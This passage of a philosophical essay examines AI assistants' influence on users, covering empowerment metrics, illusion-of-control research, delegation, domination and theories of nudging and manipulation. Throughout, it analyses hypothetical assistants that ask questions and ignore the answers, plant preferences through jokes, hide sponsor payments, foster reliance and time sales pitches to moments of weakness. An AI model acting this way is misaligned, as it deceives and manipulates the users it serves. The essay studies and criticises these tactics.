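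Now suppose the assistant always delivers B when she picks B, but when she picks A, it delivers A only 80% of the time and B otherwise. If she ends up with A, she must have picked it, but if she ends up with B, she could have picked either. Her picks carry the most information when she picks A about 44% of the time. She then gets A about 35% of the time, so the observer starts with 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Learning that she picked B removes all of it. Learning that she picked A leaves 0.72 bits, because the assistant might not comply. She picks A 44% of the time, so the average left over is 0.31 bits. Learning her pick therefore removes 0.62 bits on average. By this measure, an assistant that ignores one in five requests for A has taken away more than a third of her control over the choice.

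In the planted wish case, however, her empowerment is the full 1 bit, because she would get A if she picked it. The measure does not depend on why she no longer wants to pick it.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called *effective empowerment*, which drops the maximum and uses the person's real behaviour. If months of jokes about data have led the user to pick B 95% of the time, the score falls to about 0.29 bits, and if she always picks B, it falls to zero. But someone who has loved low bills since childhood, and whom nobody has steered, also always picks B and scores zero. So the score changes when a wish is planted, but it can't distinguish a planted wish from a firm one.

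Another option is to measure influence in the opposite direction, from the surroundings to the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as how far its observations can shape its actions, and proves that this equals the empowerment of the agent's surroundings. This measure would include an assistant's power over its user, but also a good teacher's power over a student. Zero plasticity wouldn't be ideal, because a user who had none couldn't benefit from open advice. Abel and colleagues also suggest that a system without any plasticity isn't an agent at all.

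### Assistants built to empower people

Several groups have nevertheless designed assistants to raise their users' empowerment, because such an assistant doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces the idea to Salge and Polani's proposed substitute in 2017 for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which included keeping people's empowerment high. Later researchers mostly used stand-ins that are easier to compute, such as the variety of situations a person can still reach.

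Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help programmers. They trained a model to complete only code that another model could easily predict, and to stop where the next step became uncertain, leaving that decision to the programmer. Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would enjoy using the new one more. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them, 8.1% instead of 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. These results are encouraging, but they show what people liked and kept in a 15-minute session, which isn't a close measure of control. The method also stops where text is hard to predict, which isn't always where a decision matters. If nearly everyone in the user's position chose plan B, a form-filling assistant trained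 this way might select that plan for her, just as it would fill in her postcode.

The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, posted on an online forum, goes much further, claiming that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of our values because more power helps with almost any of them. A commenter asked how the essay's measure of empowerment would treat two AIs. One spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. The other spends Monday brainwashing the person to want more power, so that she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday onwards. The author replied that an AI more capable than humans would find it more effective to create the wealth directly. That may be true, but it only explains why such an AI wouldn't choose brainwashing, not whether the measure would count brainwashing as a loss. An assistant paid by a phone company also has other reasons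 to brainwash people.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that maximising empowerment can fail even when nobody tampers with the person's aims. In one example, a person has three moves and one of four possible goals. One assistant blocks all the goals but lets her flip any of seven switches unrelated to them. She can flip one switch or do nothing at each move, which gives her eight options each time and an empowerment of 9 bits over three moves. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she has. This allows only 13 outcomes (she reaches one of four goals at one of three moments, or reaches none), so her empowerment is 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore give her the switches and block her goals. In the phone-plan example, such an assistant would let the user pick her ringtone, wallpaper and voicemail greeting, then sign her up for B.

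An interface could also swap the results, delivering B whenever the user asked for A, and A whenever she asked for B. Information measures can't detect this, because her choice would still carry 1 bit of information about the result. If she knew about the swap, she could get what she wanted by asking for the other option, but otherwise she would never get it.

A newer measure fixes both faults. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) start with how likely a person would be to attain each of many goals she might have, if she tried. They raise each probability to a power (they favour squaring), add the results, and take the base-2 logarithm. Ignoring a discount for delay, a free choice between two plans again scores 1 bit and an empty choice scores 0. The assistant that honours A 80% of the time scores about 0.71. Useless switches add nothing to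 the score, and an undetected swap reduces both probabilities to zero.

Heitzig and Potham use simple mathematical models to predict that an AI pursuing this measure would keep its menus short enough for people to cope with, ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and make binding commitments so that people could plan around it. They also expect it might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when true beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. A planted wish still scores 1 bit, because the measure is designed to ignore which goal the person actually has. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that empowerment can't be judged by looking only at the outside world, since an assistant's behaviour also shapes beliefs and preferences. When an assistant is unsure what someone wants, it should avoid narrowing her capacity to revise her views.

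Raising one person's empowerment can also lower another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated person in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds. Their everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms.

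### Delegation and its limits

A user can keep control even when an assistant decides something for her. Suppose she tells it to keep her phone bill under $30 a month, make sure she never runs out of data, and otherwise leave her alone. It switches her to another plan without asking, so she has no say in that decision. But she set the limits, she can look at the bill, and she can take the job back. What she pays next year depends on her wishes more reliably than if she had to keep track of phone plans herself. Buijsman and colleagues similarly argue that giving up autonomy in one task can increase it over larger goals, as when a programmer loses some ability to write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant.

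The user with an empty choice has no such arrangement with her assistant, because she never set the task, has no reason to check it, and doesn't know there is anything to revoke.

A person may be formally able to set an AI's task, check its work and take the task back, yet be unable to do any of these effectively. Checking requires some sign that things have gone wrong. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a radiologist can see when a patient has failed to hold their breath during a scan, whereas AI systems usually give no comparable warning. Taking a task back requires the skill to do it. In a study they cite, students gave each other better feedback on their work with the help of an AI tool, but did significantly worse when the researchers removed it.

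Oberman gives this process a mathematical form. In his model, a person follows an adviser's recommendation some fraction of the time, and the adviser's own messages can raise that fraction. He compares this to a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. If the adviser is rewarded for the person's approval in each round, building up reliance benefits the adviser only if the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the adviser's best strategy is to cultivate reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. Those exact numbers follow from the model's assumptions and can't be applied to real users. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own. It does show how checking a limit on influence only once, at the start, can miss what happens later.

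Throughout Oberman's model the person wants the same things as before and becomes less able to get them, which he calls "goals intact and hands tied". He leaves the opposite case, "hands free and aim moved", to future work. Buijsman and colleagues consider losing control over one's decisions and values "much more problematic" than losing it over coding or mental arithmetic, and planted wish suggests one reason. The user can still set the task, check the result and take the job back, but she does all three by the standards that the assistant gave her. When she looks at her bill, she is pleased. (How often assistants have effects of this kind is an empirical matter; *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations, found severe disempowerment to be rare in percentage terms.)

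People sometimes choose to let an assistant shape what they want. A user who is tired of wasting money might ask her assistant to make her thriftier, including through jokes. Her tastes could end up the same as in the planted wish case, and she might not notice each joke influencing her. But she chose the direction beforehand, and she can check whether she is changing in the way she asked.

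## Is feeling in control enough?

The user who asks her assistant to make her thriftier gives up some control and doesn't seem to lose by it. One could go further and say that control was never the point, provided her life goes well and she feels in charge of it. The best version of this argument has four steps:

1. Control matters to people only because of how their lives go and feel.
2. Feeling in control brings most of the benefit.
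3. Steering can keep that feeling intact and improve the results.
4. So steering that does both wrongs nobody.

We can call this the *argument from welfare*. Philosophers use "welfare" to mean how well a person's life goes for them. People already tolerate mild forms of such steering. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) mentions crosswalk and lift buttons that do nothing. People usually defend these buttons by saying that little depends on them and that they give users a sense of control. Researchers call them *placebo controls*, after the sugar pills doctors sometimes give in place of medicine.

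### How much good the feeling does

The most striking evidence that felt control is good for people comes from patients with panic disorder, who tend to panic when they breathe air with extra carbon dioxide. Sanderson and colleagues (1989) had 20 of them breathe such air for 15 minutes and gave each a dial that did nothing. The patients believed the dial would reduce the gas whenever a light was on. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten, but all 20 got the full dose. Those who saw the light, and so thought they had control, reported fewer and milder symptoms and were significantly less likely to panic.

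This experiment measured suffering, so it bears directly on welfare. But it was tiny, and a later experiment with 37 patients, some of whom had a working dial, didn't find that the dial made panic rarer. *Controllability and Human Stress*, a review of older research, supports the general idea. It reports that people seem calmer while waiting for something unpleasant if they can control it, even if they never use that control, though it also points out weaknesses in the methods.

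The best-known research on the subject concerns lotteries. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as expecting success to be more likely than the odds justify. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the most famous experiment. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Some picked their own ticket, and the experimenter gave the others theirs. Just before the draw, Langer asked what they would sell the ticket for. Those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. In another experiment, Langer gave some people their ticket's three numbers over several days and others all three at once, then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had received the numbers gradually, 64% kept the old ticket,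 compared with 32% of the rest.

Neither experiment shows that anyone was better off. A high asking price shows attachment to a ticket, and the people who refused the swap gave up a better chance of winning. Clark and Wohl describe a similar problem in casinos, where some slot machines have a button for stopping the reels, although the machine has already settled the result by the time the reels spin. Many gamblers who press the button and win feel strongly that they caused the win, and Clark and Wohl warn that illusory control may keep people gambling and losing.

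It is also doubtful that an empty choice produces Langer's illusion at all. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried in four experiments to replicate Langer's finding and a related one, and failed each time. Klusowski, Small and Simmons later ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, publishing their analysis plans in advance (*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, 2021). In a dice lottery, people who chose their own numbers felt no more likely to win than people given random ones.

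A few of the experiments, in which a prize lay in one of three boxes, did seem to show the illusion, because people who chose a box rated its chances slightly higher. But between a quarter and a third of people thought the boxes had unequal chances before anyone had chosen. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will choose it if she can, but a random draw gives it to her only one time in three. So the choosers more often held a box they had favoured from the start. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the test with 3,064 people. Before any selection, 21% gave the boxes unequal odds, compared with 22% after either a random draw or a free choice.

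These experiments mostly measured confidence, which isn't the same as the feeling of having decided, though people in the card-forcing studies did rate their impact higher when they didn't know that their choices were empty. But one of Klusowski and colleagues' experiments gave people something very close to an empty choice. They put four identical-looking chocolates in front of each person and said the flavours might differ, though all four were plain dark chocolate. Some people chose one, and others got one at random. After eating it, the choosers rated their satisfaction at 7.11 out of 9 and the others at 7.00, a difference that could easily be chance. A third group could either choose a chocolate or get one at random, and 69% preferred to get one at random. People in this experiment had no way to tell the chocolates apart, whereas the phone user thinks she is expressing a preference.

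Placebo controls on a screen did better at first. In a study also called *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. According to Hsu and colleagues, a slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity but actually shuffled them raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

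Hsu and colleagues, including Kristen Vaccaro, tried to explain the effect, but most of it disappeared in their study. They showed 762 Americans a Twitter feed for one minute, with no setting, a working popularity slider, a slider that only shuffled the posts, or a button that swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points when converted to the same scale. Only 28% of people with the shuffling slider touched it, and doing so raised their estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. One possible explanation is that people in the earlier study saw only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider let them see more. Part of the original benefit may have come from this real effect. Both studies also measured comfort, which doesn't show whether the feed did people any good.

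*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) measured results as well as satisfaction. Participants predicted where high school students had ranked on a maths test, from 1 to 100, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 places on average. When they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 places. In a second experiment, shrinking the permitted adjustment from 10 places to two barely reduced acceptance, from 71% to 68%, while 47% accepted the model when they couldn't change anything.

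In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 places were as satisfied as people who could adjust them freely. In the second round, when they could choose their method, those who made limited adjustments were wrong by 17.9 places on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement. This is good evidence that limiting people's control can keep them content and improve results. But the control they had was real, if small, and they knew its limits. The results therefore favour giving people a small say and telling them how small it is, not pretending that they have one.

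In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. Users who felt better able to shape the AI's output also felt more in control and reported greater gains in what they could do. Users who actually had control would presumably give the same answers, so the survey can't show that feeling in control is enough without actual control. The Decision Lab's *Preserving Human Agency When AI Makes the Decisions*, an article from a consultancy, states without citing a study that well-being depends on the feeling of agency and not on the ability to decide. Its example is a person who is free to do whatever she wants but whose actions always have unintended consequences. She would feel that she lacked control, but she would also actually lack it, because her actions don't have the results she wants.

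So the second step of the argument is true of some frightened people but doubtful for most others. In ordinary settings, feeling in control without having any control seems to have almost no benefit.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick challenged the first step, that control matters only because of how lives go and feel. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone might believe she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. If he is right, people can lose something without feeling the loss. Making our own decisions might be one of the things we want to actually do.

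A common reply is that people reject the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had always lived in such a machine, then asked whether they would like to leave. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87% wanted to stay. When they were told nothing about the life outside, 46% did, and when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), asked people to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither option was more familiar. The machine was chosen by 55%. When Weijers gave people a version of Nozick's own story, 84% chose reality.

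These results show that attachment to the familiar explains much of the resistance to the machine, but not necessarily all of it. More than half of the students who knew nothing about the life outside wanted to leave everything familiar for it, and it's hard to see why they would if they cared only about their experiences. We can't learn from polls what is good for people, but these at least undermine the idea that everybody shares Nozick's intuition.

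The phone user's situation is also much less extreme, because Plan B is a real plan with a real bill. A defender of the argument from welfare can therefore agree with Nozick about the machine and say that a life goes well when a person actually gets what she wants, rather than only feeling that she has. But if the user also wanted to pick her own plan, an empty choice didn't give her that, though she thinks it did. To avoid this problem, the defender has to say either that only experiences count after all, which brings back the objection about the machine, or that she never cared about picking a phone plan. That last claim would be true of many people, but it is less likely to be true when the choice is about a medical treatment or a career.

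### Felt control as an alarm

People use the feeling of control to notice when something is wrong, which the third step overlooks when it treats the feeling as a benefit to preserve. If a driver brakes and the car doesn't slow down, she stops feeling in control and pulls over. Shepherd suggests that the feeling exists to help people notice and correct large errors, and this applies to assistants as well. A user who senses that her answers make no difference can complain, check the plan herself or use a different assistant. If the assistant keeps her feeling in control whatever happens, she won't do any of these things when it has misjudged her needs or when its owner has started taking payment for its recommendations.

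Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves when a feed didn't match what they expected from their settings, even if the settings worked at random. A phone user who ended up with too little data might similarly conclude that she had answered the question badly.

An assistant that keeps people feeling in control when they aren't may remove a useful warning, even though card tricks can fool that feeling. Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing made people feel more likely to get a good result when it really improved their chances, but mostly not when it made no difference. This suggests that people's expectations follow actual control fairly well when the situation is clear to them.

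A better reply is that other checks could replace users' feelings. Lift passengers don't need to feel whether the brakes are sound, because inspectors check them. Outside auditors could test whether assistants find people the best phone plans, and could catch a company that sold its recommendations. This would make it much safer not to rely on users' feelings. But auditors mainly learn how an assistant treats people in general. They don't know that this user is about to move to a house without broadband. When she tells the assistant she wants "plenty of data", her answer may be the only sign of this that anyone gets. The assistant would be justified in ignoring it only if it knew her needs so well that she couldn't tell it anything new.

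Users with real control can also overrule an assistant that was right. Suppose an assistant picks the wrong plan for 10 users in 100. If all 100 can change the plan, some of those 10 will notice the mistake and switch to the right one, but some of the other 90 will switch away from it. If every wrong plan does equal harm, control improves results only when more people correct a mistake than make one. If the assistant is wrong for only 1 user in 100, control can fix at most one mistake, so results get worse if even two users wrongly overrule it. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment illustrates the problem, since people who adjusted the model freely did worse than those who chose to leave its forecasts alone, whose forecasts were off by 18.2 places. But the model in that experiment did not change and was not skewed to serve anyone's interests. If a company starts taking payment for what its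 assistant recommends, the share of wrong plans could jump overnight, and last year's error rate would not predict the change.

### Having a good plan by someone's goodwill

Even if the user gets the right plan and feels fine, she got it because the assistant, or the company behind it, wanted her to have it. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the republican idea of freedom that Oberman draws on, calls this *domination* in *Republicanism* (1997). A person is dominated when somebody else can interfere in her choices at will. His *Just Freedom* (2014) gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law and customs of the time let him forbid any of it, so on Pettit's view she is not free.

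Pettit argues for this by saying that the alternative has an absurd consequence. If freedom only required that nobody was likely to interfere, Nora could become free by charming Torvald into leaving her alone. To be free, she needs him to lose the power to stop her. Pettit's view still allows delegation, because interference doesn't dominate a person if she controls it, as she does when an assistant makes decisions in a job she can take back.

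A *welfarist*, who thinks that only welfare matters morally, can accept that Nora's position is bad and explain why without appealing to domination. Torvald might change his mind. Nora has to watch his moods, and she probably stops asking for things he won't like. All of this makes her life worse. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have made a related argument about freedom. They argue that a person's freedom is reduced according to how likely others are to interfere, so a power nobody will ever use doesn't reduce it.

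This reply is stronger for the phone user than for Nora. Nora doesn't flatter her assistant or fear it, because she doesn't know it has any power over her answer. The only remaining concern is the risk that the company might change its policy for millions of users at once. Without that risk, Pettit would still object on her behalf, but the welfarist wouldn't. It is hard to say who is right, because we formed our intuitions about power in a world where any powerful person could start treating people badly, and those intuitions may not be reliable in a case where that can't happen.

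The fourth step of the argument also assumes that nobody can wrong a person without making her life worse. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein imagines someone who slips into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves no trace. Most people would think you have a complaint against him, though you are no worse off and will never know. The welfarist can reply that we all benefit from a rule against entering other people's homes, and that the intruder broke it.

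But the same kind of reasoning counts against empty choice. Suppose companies let assistants ask questions and ignore the answers whenever they are confident about the result. Once people learned of this policy, they would have reason to doubt every question an assistant asked, even when their answer would count. Hsu and colleagues suggest that such distrust can make even settings that work less satisfying, and that it may already lead some people to believe they see personalised ads after turning them off. The benefit of empty choices therefore depends on keeping the practice secret. A welfarist who counts all its effects has a reason to oppose it as a general policy, even if it does no harm in a particular case.

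### What is wrong with empty choice

If the user in empty choice has lost something, it may be because control is valuable in itself or because it is a safeguard. People often treat these two claims as one because, with the assistants we have, both support giving her a real say.

How much she has lost depends on why control matters. If control has value in itself, the loss depends on how much she cares about making the decision herself, so it could be trivial for a phone plan and serious for her child's school. If control is only a safeguard, the loss shrinks as assistants improve. Seeing control only as a safeguard also gives no reason to object to taking a decision away from someone who would reliably get it wrong, while anyone who values control for its own sake would need a further reason to allow it.

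Attitudes toward medical placebos suggest that both claims have supporters. In a 2013 survey that Hsu and colleagues cite, 76% of people found a placebo treatment acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. The larger group's approval depended on the doctor's certainty, as one would expect if they mainly wanted protection from mistakes. The smaller group seems to object to something other than the risk. But deceiving a patient about a pill isn't the same as taking away her control, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

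For the phone plan, we don't have to decide between the two claims. The assistant could say, "I'd put you on B, because it covers what you use and costs less. Tell me if you'd rather have another." She would get the same plan and keep a real say. The empty question could be better for her only if it gave her a stronger feeling of having chosen and that feeling did her some good. The chocolates and the Twitter feeds suggest that the feeling would do her very little good, and she would lose her chance to correct a mistake. So the argument from welfare doesn't justify the empty question, even if only welfare matters.

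The panic patient is a harder case. If Sanderson and colleagues were right, believing she can turn down the gas is what helps her, and telling her the truth about the dial would stop it from helping. Her session also lasts only 15 minutes, with other people there to stop it if something goes wrong. Neither reason for deceiving her applies to an assistant that manages someone's money or medical care for years.

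## Nudges, persuasion and manipulation

An empty question makes the user's decision irrelevant without changing it. Most steering instead leaves the decision to her but influences how she makes it. Philosophers have discussed this kind of influence mostly when writing about nudges, which some consider manipulation and others a sort of advice.

### Kinds of nudge

Thaler and Sunstein's original definition of a nudge covers "any aspect of the choice architecture" that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) point out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that, taken literally, this would include a 10,000-volt electric shock, because a shock isn't an economic incentive. They prefer Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's definition, under which a nudge also can't make the alternatives take much more time or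 trouble, or bring much more social disapproval.

The words "any aspect" also allow for nudges that nobody intended. A phone plan listed first because its name begins with A would count. Hansen and Jespersen call something a nudge only when someone is trying to influence behaviour. That sense is more useful here because we want to know what an assistant may try to do.

Even then, "nudge" covers very different things. Some nudges inform people. Martin Wilkinson, a political theorist, gives the example of a government that makes credit card companies tell customers clearly how much they pay in interest and fees. (Schmidt and Engelen wouldn't call this a nudge, but Sunstein would.) Other nudges prompt reflection without favouring any answer, such as a cooling-off period that lets a buyer reconsider an impulse purchase. Others work through inattention or inertia. If a company enrols its staff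 in a pension plan unless they opt out, many will stay in because they never get round to leaving.

An assistant could use all three kinds with the phone user. It could show her what each plan costs per year. It could remind her, before she confirms, that she ran out of data in March, and ask whether she wants to reconsider. Or it could renew plan B every year unless she objects.

The same nudge can also work differently on different people. Wilkinson's water bill shows how much water an average household uses. Some people presumably cut down because they don't want to be worse than their neighbours. Wilkinson saw that his household used more than the average, suspected a leak, and fixed it.

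We can't separate good nudges from bad ones just by asking whether the person stops to think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A patient may think hard about the operation and still be swayed by which number the surgeon mentioned.

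### Do nudges bypass reasoning?

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, argues that when a nudge exploits a psychological quirk, the cause of the person's action isn't a reason for it. A student who takes the carrots because they are at eye level wouldn't say that their position made them worth eating. Bovens also describes car buyers who add an expensive radio that they would never pay for the next day. They usually try to be more consistent once someone points this out. Bovens takes this as a sign that they had been following a rule they couldn't identify with, and says that such mechanisms "typically work better in the dark".

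Bovens applies the argument even to people who nudge themselves. On this view, a dieter acts autonomously when she moves the carrots to the front of her fridge, but not when she later picks them. That seems harsh, given that her plan is working, and it suggests that we shouldn't judge a person's control one action at a time.

Hausman and Welch made a related charge in a 2010 article, which Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* For them, autonomy is the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice. They think this could threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than a law requiring seat belts, because a driver who reluctantly buckles up has at least decided to obey. They admit that persuasion is rarely pure and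 that a soft smile may succeed where an argument failed, but they still see a large difference in aim between offering someone facts and taking advantage of her inattention.

Wilkinson also thinks a nudge manipulates people only if it uses a manipulative method and the nudger is trying to control what they do. If the designers of an opt-out pension are glad when people with good reasons to leave do so, they aren't manipulating anyone. Officials clearly want a particular result when they plan to nudge first and regulate if that fails. We could apply this to an assistant by asking whether it signs the user up for plan C when she says she would prefer it, or looks for another way to get her to take B.

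The philosopher Neil Levy replies that most nudges don't bypass reasoning. When someone puts an option first or makes it the default, other people reasonably take this as a recommendation. Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient. When they had to decide whether to order a scan, 54% did. When they read that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead rather than cancelling it. The researchers thought this was a bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same, but Levy points out that another doctor's opinion is also evidence.

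This is a good account of silent ordering. The assistant puts B first because it rates B best, so a user who treats the order as a recommendation understands it correctly. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, one chatbot put sponsored books first, so anyone who made the same inference was mistaken. On Levy's view, a list like that gives people a bad reason, as a lie would, rather than bypassing their reasoning.

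Levy's reply works less well for some of Bovens's examples. Employees are more willing to commit next year's pay rise to their pension than to give up money they already receive. An employer who knows this can get them to save more by asking early. But employees learn nothing from the timing about how much they need to save, and it's hard to see the timing as a recommendation.

Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* also describes "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to evidence, for example by presenting it through a source they won't dismiss. An assistant might quote a magazine the user trusts. A critic could still object that the assistant picked the magazine for its effect on her, since the evidence is equally strong whoever reports it. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, but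 warns that designers can rely on this reasoning to lead people towards the designers' own ends. In the hidden sponsor case, the user may sensibly weigh everything the assistant tells her, and the provider of plan B profits from her doing so.

### If some influence is unavoidable

In his book with Thaler, Sunstein also argues that there is always some choice architecture. A cafeteria manager, for example, has to put something at eye level. Sunstein and Thaler therefore call opposition to nudges "a literal non-starter".

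But it doesn't follow that the manager may choose an arrangement in order to steer people, which is what they need to show to defend nudging. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry imagines a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for his interview. Jones isn't excused just because some bumping was unavoidable. Hansen and Jespersen make the same point with a more extreme example: everyone has to die eventually, but this doesn't permit anyone to kill.

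Both examples involve serious harm, so a defender of nudging could say that they prove little about nudges that help people. Suppose instead that Jones deliberately bumps a stranger out of the way of a falling suitcase. This seems fine, but it would seem just as fine on a nearly empty train, where he could easily have avoided touching anyone. So in both the harmful and the helpful case, the crowd makes no difference, and what matters is what Jones was trying to do to the other passenger. Similarly, if an assistant may put plan B first to get the user to take it, the justification can't be that lists need an order.

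The assistant could instead shuffle the plans, sort them by price, or ask her how she would like them sorted. Each would influence her choice, but none would be meant to lead her to a particular plan. Pedersen (2022) reports in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* that critics of nudging rely on this distinction, objecting that people who intentionally shape others' choices impose their will on them. Pedersen defends the practice anyway. Hausman and Welch take a middle position. They accept that shaping must be permissible when nobody can avoid it, but think that deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another even when chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly.

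However, shuffling the plans isn't entirely innocent. If the assistant has information showing that B suits the user and that people favour the top of a list, it can predict that a random order will sometimes lead her to a worse plan. That result isn't the aim, but the assistant's designers would still be partly responsible for it. The sound part of Thaler and Sunstein's argument seems to be that leaving the order to chance isn't automatically more respectful than choosing it well.

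The argument covers only choices that somebody has to make. One of the plans must come first, but nobody has to talk the user into B, hide a payment from her, or raise the subject when she is tired. Adding that she can always choose otherwise doesn't help much either. As Hansen and Jespersen note, people recommend nudges precisely because humans often fail to choose as they would on reflection.

### What makes influence manipulative

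If manipulation is wrongful influence that is neither force nor plain persuasion, we still need to know what makes it wrongful. Most philosophers look for a further feature that explains this, such as deception. Most also think manipulation can be justified in an emergency, as when an interrogator makes a terrorist feel guilty so that she reveals where she hid a bomb. So "wrongful" here means that there is a presumption against manipulation, which strong enough reasons can defeat.

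On one family of accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses reasoning. This would cover subliminal messages, which work less well than people imagine, but it leaves out almost all the ways people manipulate each other. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) gives a weaker version, in which an influence is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. This also covers a phone company that puts a countdown clock beside an offer so that customers will sign before thinking about it.

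But a candidate who dresses up for a job interview isn't trying to engage anyone's reflection either. She hopes her suit will make a good impression, even though it is little evidence of what she is like on other days. It would be odd to call this manipulation. Sunstein could answer that an interviewer doesn't need to reflect on a suit, so the influence engages enough reflection for the situation. His definition would then depend mostly on the word "sufficiently", and we would need to know which influences are wrongful before we could apply it.

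Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Beliefs ought to be true, fear ought to fit the danger, and attention ought to go to what is relevant. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards as the manipulator understands them. Shakespeare's Iago is a clear case, because he makes Othello jealous while knowing there is no reason for it. A friend who sincerely but wrongly believes that you should dread running out of data isn't manipulating you when she passes on her fear.

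Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that defining manipulation as trickery leaves out pressure. In one example, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. She may be right to believe him, and her alarm may be reasonable. In his more recent theory, from 2025, Noggle tries to include such cases by saying that pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. But if eating a bad lunch really is the best way to keep her husband safe, it's hard to say what mistake she makes by eating it.

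Other philosophers have therefore treated pressure as the central feature of manipulation. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The three writers place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that people can't reasonably resist. This account fits the doctor and the husband, but not Iago, who doesn't need to pressure Othello at all. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept that manipulation also takes other forms. We could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but that wouldn't explain why such different things share a name.

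*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition closely fits an assistant that has learned that the user agrees to almost anything late at night and waits until then to pitch plan B.

The view that manipulation must be hidden doesn't fit an open guilt trip. Suppose a father tells his adult daughter, with a heavy sigh, that he'll be fine on his own at Christmas, as usual. She knows exactly what he wants and how he is trying to get it, and may even tell him so, but she feels guilty anyway and cancels her holiday. He has manipulated her without hiding anything. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, or at least deniable, but the father's intention is as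 obvious as his method.

People can also fail to notice an influence that isn't manipulative. Suppose an assistant's designers choose a pleasant typeface, and it leads the user to read further down the list of plans than she otherwise would. She doesn't notice the typeface or its effect. Nobody would call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues can agree, because they require manipulation to exploit a weakness as well as be hidden, and liking clear letters isn't a weakness. Being hidden is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an influence to be manipulative.

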